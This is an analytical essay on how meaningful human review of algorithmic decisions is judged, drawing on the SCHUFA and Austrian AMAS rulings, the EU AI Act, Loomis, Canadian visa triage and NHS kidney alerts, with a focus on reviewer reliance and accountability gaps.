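Since the ruling, how heavily a reviewer relied on the score has mattered more than whether a reviewer took part. A high rate of agreement doesn't show how heavily reviewers relied on the score. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 95 of them based on income and debts alone, the score changed little. If they would have refused only 40, the score was responsible for most of the refusals. The bank's records would look the same in both cases. The Court also set no numerical limit on reliance.

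Some cases are easy to classify. datenschutz notizen's *Automated Credit Scoring Under Scrutiny in Europe* describes an Austrian energy supplier that confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it about a minute later. The country's data protection authority reconstructed the process and found that no human had been involved. In September 2025 it barred the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on that customer's score for automated decisions without the customer's consent. An employment service whose advisers interview every client is much harder to classify.

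### Austria's three groups of job seekers

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), began developing AMAS, a scoring system for job seekers, in 2016. The name abbreviates the German for "labour market opportunities assistance system". The facts of the dispute that followed come mainly from *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof).

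AMAS estimated how likely a person was to be employed for a certain number of days within a set period. It used ten facts: age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairments, caring responsibilities, occupation, employment history, the regional labour market and length of registration with the AMS. It then placed the person in one of three groups. The descriptions of the support offered to each group come from the trade news site PPC Land.

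| Prospects | Support |
|---|---|
| High | Quick placement in a job |
| Medium | Intensive help, with every kind of support available |
| Low | 90–95% of support measures, but no expensive specialised training |

The AMS wanted to spend most on the middle group, where it expected its help to make the biggest difference. The restriction may have mattered little to most job seekers in the low group, but it could have kept someone who wanted to retrain for a skilled trade from getting the one measure they needed.

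Critics objected most to the use of sex, age and health. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco note that the model automatically deducted points for being a woman. The government defended this by saying that the model had to show people's chances as realistically as possible, and that employers do treat women differently. If the deduction moved a woman from the high group to the middle one, she would get more help, but if it moved her from the middle group to the low one, she would lose access to the most expensive courses.

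Advisers were to make the final decision on each job seeker's group. They had to discuss the model's result with the job seeker and could ask about motivation, addiction, debt and housing, which the model did not include. If the job seeker disagreed with the adviser's view of their prospects, the adviser had to record this in the support agreement. The AMS began a pilot at the end of 2018 and planned to require all advisers to use AMAS from 1 January 2021.

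### The ban and the first two rulings

On 16 August 2020, the data protection authority banned the use of AMAS from the planned launch date unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. It argued that a public body needed a law specifically authorising this kind of profiling, and that AMAS also breached Article 22. Only internal instructions gave advisers the final decision, and in the authority's view these instructions did not bind the AMS and could not be enforced by any outside body. The authority also thought that some advisers might rely on the score alone.

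The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban that December. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention, so the article did not apply as long as advisers had the final say. The authority had warned that shorter appointments would lead advisers to adopt the scores routinely. The court declined to consider this because it treated the system's lawfulness as separate from the AMS's duty to prevent misuse. On that approach, the amount of time an adviser had for each client would not affect whether the system was lawful.

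The authority appealed to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, which waited for the SCHUFA ruling and overturned the lower court's judgment two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. Its judges pointed out that the bank in the SCHUFA case had also had the final say. Instructions and training might show that advisers did not choose a group based only on the score, but the score could still be decisive.

The judges did not decide whether AMAS was an automated decision, although Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco read this judgment as classifying it as one. The lower court had made no findings about what else advisers would consider or how much weight they would give the score, so the judges could not tell whether the score was decisive and sent the case back for a new hearing. They did decide that the AMS could lawfully process the data, including data about health, to assess people's prospects, but that the employment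 service statute did not authorise an automated decision under Article 22. Unless the AMS could find another legal basis, its case depended on how much its advisers would rely on the score.

### Why the AMS won in 2025

On 1 September 2025, in case W256 2235360-1, the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban again, and this time it looked closely at what advisers were supposed to do. According to PPC Land, which quotes the ruling at length, the judges found that the advisers' role was more than a formality.

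Their reasons cover much of what makes review meaningful. Advisers could depart from the score, and had to if their own assessment differed. The software could not overwrite their changes. They could read why the system had put someone in a particular group and, if it looked wrong, ask a designated colleague in the regional office to check. They were trained on what the model left out, including the details of people's qualifications, since it divided education into only three levels. NEGZ's *Nach SCHUFA und AMS-Algorithmus*, a lawyer's presentation on the case, adds that the training taught advisers to treat the score as a second opinion.

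Advisers always had to interview job seekers before the assessment. This guaranteed a conversation, but not enough time for it. The AMS also planned to monitor how often advisers changed the system's results, so that it could step in if some of them accepted every score. Job seekers who disagreed with an assessment could complain to an ombudsman at their office.

The AMS gained almost nothing from its victory. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had deleted everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020 because of the ban, losing work worth about €2.5 million. Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, said it would not revive the project and that anyone building such a system now would probably use AI instead of AMAS's regression calculations. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the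 court did not permit an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

### Review as designed and as practised

The court mainly judged review as the AMS had designed it. The judges said there were "no indications" that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite their instructions. But few such indications could have emerged, because AMAS never ran nationally, advisers in the pilot took part voluntarily, and most advisers never used the system.

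There is a good defence of the court's approach. The authority had imposed its ban before the launch, so it too was predicting what advisers would do. Part of its evidence was expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations, which is true in general but doesn't show what would happen in an Austrian employment office. The AMS had also planned much more than a written instruction telling advisers to use their own judgment. If public bodies had to prove in advance how their staff would use a system day to day, they could launch almost no systems.

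The AMS could have learned a good deal from its pilot, however. Suppose 1,000 job seekers had taken part, and advisers had recorded their own choice of group before seeing the score. If they had agreed with the system about 700 people at first and about 950 after seeing the score, they would have switched to the system's choice in 250 of 300 disagreements. That would be strong evidence that they relied on it. If agreement had risen only to 720, they would have switched in just 20, and the AMS would have had a much better answer to the authority. Volunteers may be keener on a tool than colleagues who have to use it, so the AMS would have needed to repeat the exercise after the launch.

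A formal right to change the software's result is weak evidence of meaningful review, since counsellors in the Polish job centres also had that right but rarely used it. AMAS had better safeguards than the Polish system, but nobody knows whether they would have worked when counsellors had full schedules.

The other cases had firmer evidence than the AMAS case, in which the court had to apply the same test to a plan. In SCHUFA, the German court had made a finding about what banks did when they received a low score. The Austrian authority reconstructed how the energy supplier had rejected its customer. The AMAS ruling makes sense as permission to start, on the condition that someone examines the advisers' decisions after a year or so. The AMS's own monitoring would have supplied much of the evidence for that review.

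A mistake about someone's group could also have had lasting effects. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (2026) distinguishes between not selecting someone in a single transaction and an assessment that changes a person's standing within a system and determines their future opportunities. Assignment to an AMAS group looks more like the second, because it would have affected what help the job seeker could get later. It therefore deserved closer review than a one-off refusal. The article also concludes that explanations are necessary but do not protect people without genuine human oversight and a right to challenge the result.

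### What the EU's AI Act requires

The GDPR restricts what software may decide alone, while the EU's AI Act addresses whether people can properly supervise high-risk systems. Article 14 applies to the provider (the company or public body that develops the system), and Article 26 applies to the deployer (the organisation that uses it). An agency that builds its own system, as the AMS did, has both sets of duties.

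| Condition | Provider (Article 14) | Deployer (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Make it possible to ignore, override or reverse the output and to stop the system | Give oversight to people with the necessary authority |
| Competence | Enable them to understand the system's abilities and limits | Choose people with the necessary competence and training |
| Information | Enable them to interpret the output and notice faults | Follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and ensure suitable input data where it controls them |
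| Time | No specific duty | Provide "necessary support" |
| Freedom from penalty | No specific duty | No specific duty |

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But a warning won't help an adviser who has six minutes per client and a manager who dislikes overrides. "Necessary support" could reasonably include time, though the Act doesn't specify how much. Neither article addresses the penalties that lead staff to accept advice they doubt. An institution could therefore comply with much of the wording by appointing a qualified person and giving her an override button, even if she has no real chance to use it. The legal scholar Ben Green objects more broadly that people are often unable to provide the oversight such rules require.

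Under the Act, a deployer can supervise a system by checking samples and stopping it when something goes wrong. But if the system makes significant decisions about individuals, this supervision does not exempt the deployer from Article 22 of the GDPR, so a deployer that complies with the Act may still breach the GDPR.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through amendments known as the AI Omnibus. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. The rules will apply later to systems built into products such as medical devices.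 *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives a range of 2027 or 2028 for high-risk systems overall.

A successor to AMAS would probably count as high-risk if it helped decide who could get essential public support. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but not systems that profile people. Until December 2027, the GDPR will remain the more useful law for an Austrian job seeker who doubts that an adviser really reviewed the score.

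### Review before or after the decision

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules took effect in February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act does not list the conditions a reviewer must meet, but it lets ministers specify by regulation when human involvement counts as meaningful, so a future government could make the test stricter or more lenient.

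The test also matters less than it does in the EU, because British organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. Those limits would have applied to a British version of AMAS, because it used data on health impairments. But if the clerk's office left such data out, it could let software refuse him a course and bring in an adviser only if he complained.

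The German state of Schleswig-Holstein also lets people demand a review after the decision, but gives them a stronger remedy. According to the NEGZ presentation, a person can object free of charge to a decision in which AI played a large enough part, and an official has to review it within a month. If the objection succeeds, the original decision has no effect and a human has to make a new one. The same presentation suggests that the AMAS safeguards could have met the GDPR's exception for automated decisions authorised by law if Austria had put them in a statute. The AMS would then have had less need to prove that its advisers were in control.

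Reviewing decisions after someone objects saves time, because staff look only at disputed cases. An official handling ten objections a week can give each one much more attention than an adviser approving 200 scores. But this kind of review helps only people who know that something has gone wrong and are able to complain. Someone who is ill or doesn't read the language well may accept a letter that is plainly wrong. Reviewing every case before the decision can protect these people too, if the reviewer has time to do it.

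### American laws on insurance denials

Several American states require human review before a health insurer can deny care, though not for approvals. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may deny, delay or reduce care because it isn't medically necessary. Any algorithm the insurer uses must take account of the patient's own history and circumstances and can't rely solely on group data. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually, using independent medical judgment and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas went further in 2025 by forbidding automated systems from making a denial, even in part.

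Requiring review only for denials changes the usual incentives. In the immigration detention system, it was easier for an officer to follow the tool's advice to detain someone than to release them. Under these insurance laws, approval can be quick and cheap, but each denial takes up a doctor's time, so an insurer that wants to reject 300,000 requests has to pay for 300,000 reviews.

How much insurers can save by automating denials depends on how long a doctor's review has to take. The laws in California and Arizona set no minimum, so a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a file could claim to have exercised independent judgment. That claim would not be credible if the decision required reading a medical history, but at two or three minutes per file it would be harder to tell. Regulators could ask insurers to record how long doctors had each file open and how often they reversed a proposed denial.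 Regulators could also insert some proposed denials that are clearly wrong and see whether the doctors notice.

The Texas rule raises the same difficulty as SCHUFA. If a doctor sees a recommendation to refuse treatment, reads the file and agrees, it is hard to know whether the software made part of the decision. A strict reading would discourage insurers from showing doctors these recommendations, while a loose one would permit almost any decision a doctor signs.

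### Malenchik and Loomis

American courts have generally required less of judges who use risk scores in sentencing. In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), an Indiana man appealed his sentence because the judge had mentioned his high scores on two questionnaires, one about his risk of reoffending and one about substance abuse. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence, finding that the judge had given enough reasons independent of the scores. It ruled that judges may consider such scores alongside other information when tailoring a sentence, for example when deciding whether to suspend part of it or how to arrange probation. They may not treat a score as an aggravating factor or use it to set the length of the sentence.

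The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a similar view in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, in which he denied taking part. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, which rated him a high risk. Its seller treated the method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how COMPAS weighted the facts. Loomis argued that this secrecy violated his right to due process, and that the score described a group of people when he was entitled to an individual sentence.

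The court rejected his appeal but limited how judges may use the score. Judges cannot use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies have raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders. Judges may still consider the score when they assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, as long as it isn't the determining factor. That assessment is hard to separate from the decision to imprison, since a judge who thinks an offender can't live safely in the community will usually send him to prison.

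The court pointed out that although the method was secret, Loomis could check his own answers and the criminal record behind the score. This protects a defendant against false facts, but it doesn't help a judge see whether COMPAS drew a bad conclusion from true ones. A Wisconsin judge has authority, legal training and usually more time than a bail judge, but lacks some of the information needed to know how much weight the score deserves. The written warnings give judges a reason for caution, but judges can't use them to determine whether a particular score is too high.

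The Wisconsin court's test also differs from the one in SCHUFA. European law has separate rules for criminal justice, so the SCHUFA ruling would not have governed a case like Loomis's, but under its reasoning a court would ask how heavily the judge had relied on the score. The trial judge cited the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment as his reasons for refusing probation. He later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the state Supreme Court accepted this. He may have been right, but people can misjudge what influenced them, as the Allegheny screener did in denying the tool's influence.

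## Who answers for a wrong decision

Eric Loomis could appeal his sentence, but the company that sold COMPAS did not have to show him how the software weighted the facts about him. Others who challenge a decision that an institution and a reviewer made together may have the same problem. They can usually find out who signed the decision, but other people chose the software, set the cut-off and decided how much time the reviewer had.

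Suppose the invented employment office refuses a training course to a bookkeeper who has been out of work for 14 months. When the office moved its records to a new database, the supplier's software deleted the date his last job ended, so he appears to have just left it. The algorithm gives him a 55% chance of finding work within three months. With the right date it would have given him 30%, and the office offers courses to people below 40%. His adviser has six minutes for the case, accepts the recommendation and sends the refusal. A year later he is still unemployed, and the course would probably have helped.

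### Cause, blame, liability and accountability

The question of who is responsible for this refusal can mean several things. Everyone whose actions contributed to it is causally responsible, including the supplier, the managers who set the rules and the adviser. Moral blame requires more. The political theorist Dennis Thompson writes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) that people are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. Blame therefore depends on what each person knew or should have known.

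| What people knew | Who deserves blame |
|---|---|
| The adviser saw the right date on his CV and had time to correct the record | The adviser |
| Managers had known for months that dates were missing and had not warned advisers | The managers |
| Both of the above | The adviser and the managers |
| Nobody could reasonably have found the fault | Nobody |

The causes are the same in every row. Legal liability, the duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty, differs again because the law sometimes makes an organisation pay for harm even if nobody was careless. So the office might owe the bookkeeper money in the last row too.

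*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens, one of the scholars who studied Dutch student grants, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum. The forum, such as a court, a parliament or a manager, can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences, including informal ones such as bad publicity. An ombudsman with no power to punish still counts as a forum, because its findings can put pressure on those who have that power.

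Under this definition, the office doesn't become accountable just by publishing a description of its algorithm, since nobody in particular has to read it or ask about it. Controlling staff is also different from holding them to account. The office controls its adviser by telling her how to use the scores, and holds her to account by asking her to justify a refusal afterwards.

Bovens lists political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums. Parliament could ask the minister why the cut-off is 40%, while a court could ask whether the refusal was lawful and an auditor whether the records were accurate. A doctor would also answer to a professional body, which an employment adviser may not have. A charity for unemployed people could demand an explanation but might not be able to make the office give one. The bookkeeper can't start all of these inquiries himself, and the one most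 open to him, an appeal, may cover only his own file.

### Many hands

Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. At the employment office, one manager bought the database, another set the cut-off, and a third shortened the interviews and may have left before anyone noticed the effects.

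Bovens describes four ways for a forum to assign responsibility when many people contributed to a wrong decision. It can hold the organisation itself to account, which avoids having to find out who did what. It can question the director, who then questions the staff. It can pick any member to answer for the whole organisation, although this could mean punishing a receptionist for a programmer's mistake. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens considers this by far the fairest approach, but it requires the most evidence.

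Thompson accepts that organisations should pay for harm, but objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because its members still bear many of the costs and all end up either equally blamed or equally excused. He thinks forums could identify responsible individuals more often if they described failures more precisely. No single person caused every wrong refusal at the office, but somebody failed to check that the dates had transferred correctly to the new database.

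He also limits the excuse of ignorance. A senior official can still be responsible for a mistake without having foreseen it exactly, because some kinds of mistake are so common that any competent official should guard against them. By this standard, a manager who allows six minutes per client can't claim ignorance when an adviser misses a wrong date.

Sometimes the harm is far greater than the blame these individual faults would justify. Thompson proposes appointing someone to watch for flaws in the organisation's structure and correct them or recommend changes, so that a forum knows whom to question next time. He criticises the American commission on the attacks of September 2001 for refusing to blame individuals and citing a general "failure of imagination" instead. This left reformers unsure which jobs to redesign. An employment office that announced only that "the process failed" would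 leave its staff unsure which jobs to redesign too.

### The responsibility gap

The problem of many hands has long existed in bureaucracies. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a newer problem, the responsibility gap created by machines that learn. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) summarises his argument that people can be responsible only for what they know about and control. If a machine keeps learning from its surroundings, its makers and users may be unable to predict or control it. On this argument, society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for what they do.

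This argument barely applies to the bookkeeper. His office's algorithm stays the same until someone retrains it, and a simple check would have found the missing date. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias identified only one of four responsibility gaps, and that organisations can produce such gaps without a machine that learns.

| Gap | What is missing | Example at the employment office |
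|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone it would be fair to blame | Nobody could have predicted the error |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to each other | The adviser can't tell the bookkeeper why his score was high |
| Public accountability | Officials who explain decisions to a public forum | The supplier chose how the algorithm weighs each fact and keeps its reasons secret |
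| Active responsibility | People who see it as their job to prevent harm | The supplier expects advisers to catch errors, and advisers assume the supplier has checked the data |

They warn that people who can always avoid blame have less reason to be careful, and that victims become less likely to receive compensation. They also doubt that better explanations or new liability laws would be enough on their own. An explanation of the 55% score might help the adviser talk to the bookkeeper, for example, but it would not make the supplier feel obliged to test its software.

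### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes people blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents involving automated systems, along with their media coverage, and found that responsibility could fall on a person who had little control. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that this part protects the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

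The bookkeeper's adviser could easily end up in this position. The office might apologise for her mistake and send her on a course about using data critically, but leave the database unchanged. naviHealth's staff would have been similarly placed if families had blamed them for sending patients home early to meet a target their managers had reportedly set.

*Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) explains why this may be common. Staff usually remain responsible for their decisions after an organisation introduces an algorithm, but they rarely have a say in whether to introduce it. Managers then expect them to work faster while checking suggestions they may only partly understand.

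A reviewer can still deserve some of the blame when software was involved, as an adviser does if she had half an hour and the right date in front of her. To tell whether a reviewer is partly to blame or a scapegoat, a forum needs to know how much time and information she had, and what would have happened to her if she had disagreed.

### Whether splitting the roles leaves nobody to answer

Critics of the split between institution and reviewer can argue that the people with the most control over the result never have to answer for it. In their account, the office says that the adviser decided the case, and the adviser says that she followed the system's advice. The bookkeeper can challenge only his own refusal, so nobody ever asks the office about its database or its cut-off.

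The adviser made the final decision, as the office says, but this doesn't excuse the office. One party's responsibility for a mistake doesn't necessarily reduce another's. If a pharmacist supplies ten times the right dose and a nurse gives it without reading the label, the pharmacist's carelessness is no less serious because the nurse was careless too. The office chose the system, the cut-off and the length of the interview, and could have foreseen that advisers would accept most of what the system showed them.

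The strength of the adviser's excuse depends on whether she had a real chance to disagree. A recommendation may protect her from criticism in practice even when she should have known better. If she had only six minutes and no CV, her excuse is strong, but those same conditions weaken the office's claim that a person decided the case.

The bookkeeper's right to challenge more than his own refusal depends on the country. Unemployed people in Poland had no right to appeal even against their own profile. In Austria, a regulator banned an entire scoring system before its launch, though a court later annulled the ban. Where individual appeals are the only remedy, a cause shared by many wrong decisions can go unnoticed. If the missing dates led to 60 wrong refusals and three people appealed, three advisers might each correct one file and the office might record three unrelated mistakes, while the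 other 57 people went without a course. Adensamer and colleagues call the bias of individual decision-makers "retail bias" and the bias of a system applied to everyone "wholesale bias". Reviewing appeals one file at a time is much better for finding retail bias.

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) argues that AI systems do not undermine the ways people hold each other responsible. On this view, the office and the adviser can both be fully responsible, and the bookkeeper's difficulty is proving what they did and making them answer for it.

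This reply fits his case well. Once someone finds the missing date, the remaining questions are ordinary ones about who should have tested the database and who knew about the fault. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) proposes keeping records of the whole process, from commissioning a system to the effects of its decisions, so that others can review individual decisions and the system itself. The paper points out that organisations may fail to record important choices because nobody realises that a later inquiry will need them. A record of why managers settled on six-minute interviews, for instance, could matter more to the bookkeeper than a technical account of his score.

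But records are of little use to someone who can't see them. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to another organisation and was protected as intellectual property.

The reply therefore shows that someone is morally responsible, but not that anyone has to answer for the decision. Even if the managers were plainly at fault, there is an accountability gap when the evidence is missing or no forum can demand it. Dividing the roles makes such gaps more likely because managers and reviewers can blame each other. A court or regulator that can question both can close the gap.

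A decision can harm people even when nobody is at fault. If an accurate algorithm gives each of 100 people a 70% chance of finding work, about 30 of them won't find it. If the employment office denies all 100 a training course, some of those 30 will have needed one. The office should still have to explain its cut-off and reconsider anyone whose prospects turn out worse than expected.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) suggest sharing responsibility for opaque medical systems. This is sensible where several people could have prevented the harm, but it could recreate the problem of many hands unless someone specifies who has to do what.

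### How choice affects an overseer's sense of responsibility

People may take more care when they feel responsible, which is one reason to keep a person in charge. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how this feeling changes when software limits a person's choices. They asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and had up to seven seconds to choose an action. The screen always showed six actions. Depending on their group, participants could select all six, four, two or one, because the software had ruled out any others as unsafe. In the last video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they felt on a seven-point scale.

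Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, and also felt that they knew less and had less effect on the outcome. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. The one-action group also made the best decisions, and accuracy did not differ significantly among the other groups, so restricting people's actions improved safety only when it left them no real choice.

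Even the one-action group could reject the software's choice, but doing so would not have saved the drone. Across all groups, participants deliberately rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. An "approve or reject" button can therefore give a reviewer very little control. The same button could give a reviewer much more control at the employment office, where overturning a refusal would get the bookkeeper a course.

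Participants did not hold the developer more responsible when they felt less responsible themselves. The results for the software are harder to interpret, because the paper's summary reports no difference between groups, while its results section reports a difference between participants with one action and those with six. Faas and colleagues did not ask about the organisation that deployed the system, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have blamed it.

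It also measured how responsible people felt, which can be a poor guide to how responsible they were. Nobody could have prevented the last crash, but people who had a choice of actions still felt more responsible for it than those who had none. An adviser might likewise blame herself for refusing the bookkeeper even if she had no way of finding the right date. An institution could exploit this by giving its reviewers just enough choice to make them feel responsible.

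Other people may also blame the software itself. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, cite research in which people blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. They suspect that explanations could lead people to blame the software more, because a system that gives reasons seems more capable of being at fault. Explanations could also shift blame to the person affected. If the office told the bookkeeper that a recent qualification would have changed his result, it might sound as though he could have avoided the refusal. Lima and colleagues argue for these effects of explanations but did not test them.

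### Canada's visa triage

Canada's immigration department uses an algorithm to sort applications from abroad for temporary resident visas, such as visitor visas. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the government's official account of it with applicants' online discussions. According to the official account, the algorithm sorts applications by complexity and can automatically find that straightforward applicants meet the eligibility rules, but it can't refuse anyone. An officer makes the final decision on every application, including those the system has found eligible, which still need a check on whether the person is admissible to Canada.

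Officers don't see the sorting rules or the system's analysis of an application, so an officer who refuses someone can't say that the algorithm recommended it, which is one of the excuses in the employment-office argument. But the sorting can still affect who gets refused. In this invented example, two groups of applicants are equally eligible, and officers wrongly refuse 5% of those whose eligibility they assess in each group.

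| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Found eligible automatically | 400 | 200 |
| Assessed by officers | 100 | 300 |
| Wrongly refused | 5 | 15 |

People in Group B are three times as likely to be wrongly refused, even though the algorithm has refused nobody and the officers have treated both groups alike. A court reviewing one of those 15 refusals might find the officer's mistake but would have no reason to ask why so many people in Group B needed an officer's assessment.

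The government requires an impact assessment for systems like this one. The assessment has 65 questions about risks and 41 about ways to reduce them, but only nine of the risk questions require a long answer. It rated the system level 2 out of 4, meaning moderate and reversible effects. That level requires safeguards including a peer review, basic tests for bias and a way for applicants to seek redress. The assessment also says the system has "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms, partly because it automates only positive findings. It refers to bias tests, audit trails and records of overrides, but says repeatedly that many of the documents are not public.

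Canada's National Research Council carried out the peer review. It examined how the department built and tested the model, a decision tree, and praised its transparency and documentation. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

These documents give useful information about the model but much less about what happens when a file reaches an officer. Das and colleagues found that the assessment gives little detail about which facts the algorithm uses, how it defines complexity or how the sorting affects results. The peer review focuses on the model rather than on how officers decide. The department has explained its algorithm to technical experts, and an applicant can challenge an officer's refusal, but neither process necessarily examines how the algorithm and the officer work together.

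Officers may also depend on other software. Since 2018 the department has used Chinook, a Microsoft Excel-based tool, to summarise applications so officers can process them faster. Immigration lawyers have complained that officers sometimes relied on these summaries and gave generic reasons for refusing people. The department says Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions. But a summary that left out an important document could lead to a wrong refusal, and assessing only the sorting algorithm would not reveal that problem.

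The department's approach could give officers more time for difficult applications by approving simple ones quickly, and its ban on automated refusals guards against the most obvious danger. But the department should be able to show whether the sorting makes wrongful refusals more common for some groups. The assessment's bias testing covers gender but provides little information about nationality or wealth, which applicants worry about a great deal.

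### How applicants understand refusals

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) notes that research on human oversight usually focuses on the person using the system. Das and colleagues also studied the people subject to the decision. They collected 3,227 posts written between June 2021 and September 2025 on five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. About 5% of the posts concerned temporary resident visas.

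One person described a friend who was refused a visa for a four-hour stopover on the way to Japan. The friend had declared C$1,500 for the stopover. He had more money for the rest of the journey, but the form covered only the stopover. The refusal letter said that his assets and financial situation were insufficient for the purpose of his trip. It did not say what would have been sufficient, so he could not tell whether he had too little money or had described it badly.

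Other users tried to work out the rules from each other's experiences. Some asked whether their nationality or a US visa would make a difference. Others advised applicants to show that they owned property, get a letter from their employer and avoid any hint that they wanted to stay in Canada. This advice may help people with common problems but is less useful to those in unusual situations. It could also encourage applicants to present themselves misleadingly, which would give officers more to check.

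Applicants rarely discussed the algorithm. They wanted to know what officers were looking for and how long the process would take. A diagram of the decision tree would not have shown the man with the stopover how much money he needed, since the officer had refused him. The department could have helped him more by giving a specific reason.

A new application may also come too late. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her when she gave birth in November, but the department had already refused them visas once that year, and she feared that another refusal would damage their chances. A refusal is formally reversible because her parents could apply again, but a visa granted in December would not have got them there for the birth.

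The posts are not a representative sample, because people with problems are more likely to ask for help online and the researchers could not recover deleted posts. They also don't show whether the algorithm influenced any of these decisions. But they show how little some people could learn from a refusal. A person who doesn't know what went wrong will find it hard to challenge the decision or ask useful questions.

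### Patients the kidney algorithm missed

Reviewers may also have to answer for cases that an algorithm never flagged. Acute kidney injury is sudden and sometimes fatal damage to the kidneys, and it affects an estimated 15% of hospital admissions in England. In 2015 the National Health Service required hospitals there to introduce an algorithm that checks for changes in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and alerts staff to possible cases. For *Dismembering organisation* (2020), Bailey, Pierides and colleagues spent three years studying how two hospitals put the algorithm into practice, observing staff on 37 days and conducting 49 interviews.

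Hospital X connected the algorithm to its electronic patient records. The hospital expected about 40 possible cases a day from roughly 200 blood tests. For each case, the software prompted staff to confirm the diagnosis and then listed the next steps. Staff could easily reject a false alarm. But if the algorithm missed a patient, no message appeared, so there was nothing to override and no record that anyone had failed to act.

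The hospital relied on short staff meetings, held twice a day on each ward, to find these patients. Someone at the meeting had to know the patient well enough to suspect kidney damage and notice that the software had not flagged it. The meetings worked better on some wards than others, partly because it was hard to find people with the time and expertise to lead them. Different employees might order a patient's blood test, take the sample and read the result, so it would be difficult to say who should have noticed a missed case.

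Hospital Y gave the work to two specialist nurses, who checked every alert and helped wards when earlier blood results were missing. According to the paper's findings, the hospital developed its own algorithm to avoid missing anyone, which meant more false alarms. Elsewhere, the paper reports that both hospitals adopted the national algorithm, so it is hard to know how much of the difference between them was due to the nurses.

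Bailey and colleagues ask who would answer if the algorithm missed a patient who then died a preventable death. The national health service required the algorithm, Hospital X decided how to connect it, and ward staff would have cared for the patient. The researchers warn that an inquiry could reduce the staff's work to a list of computer prompts with the times they responded, and leave the algorithm unexamined. They do not report a case in which this happened.

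Hospital Y's arrangement makes it easier to find out who checked an alert, but it could also turn the nurses into a moral crumple zone. If each check took ten minutes, 40 alerts a day would take under seven hours, which two nurses could manage. A more sensitive algorithm that produced 100 alerts would need almost 17 hours, more than two eight-hour shifts. If a nurse then overlooked a patient, an inquiry would naturally question her first, but it should also ask the hospital why it had given two people more work than they could do.

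## Ways of dividing authority and how to test them

A hospital can point to two nurses as a safeguard even if they can't get through the day's alerts and so give patients little protection. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that governments around the world have likewise mistaken ineffective human oversight for a safeguard. He examined 41 documents (laws, guidance, court rulings and manuals) on what people should do when a public body uses an algorithm. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

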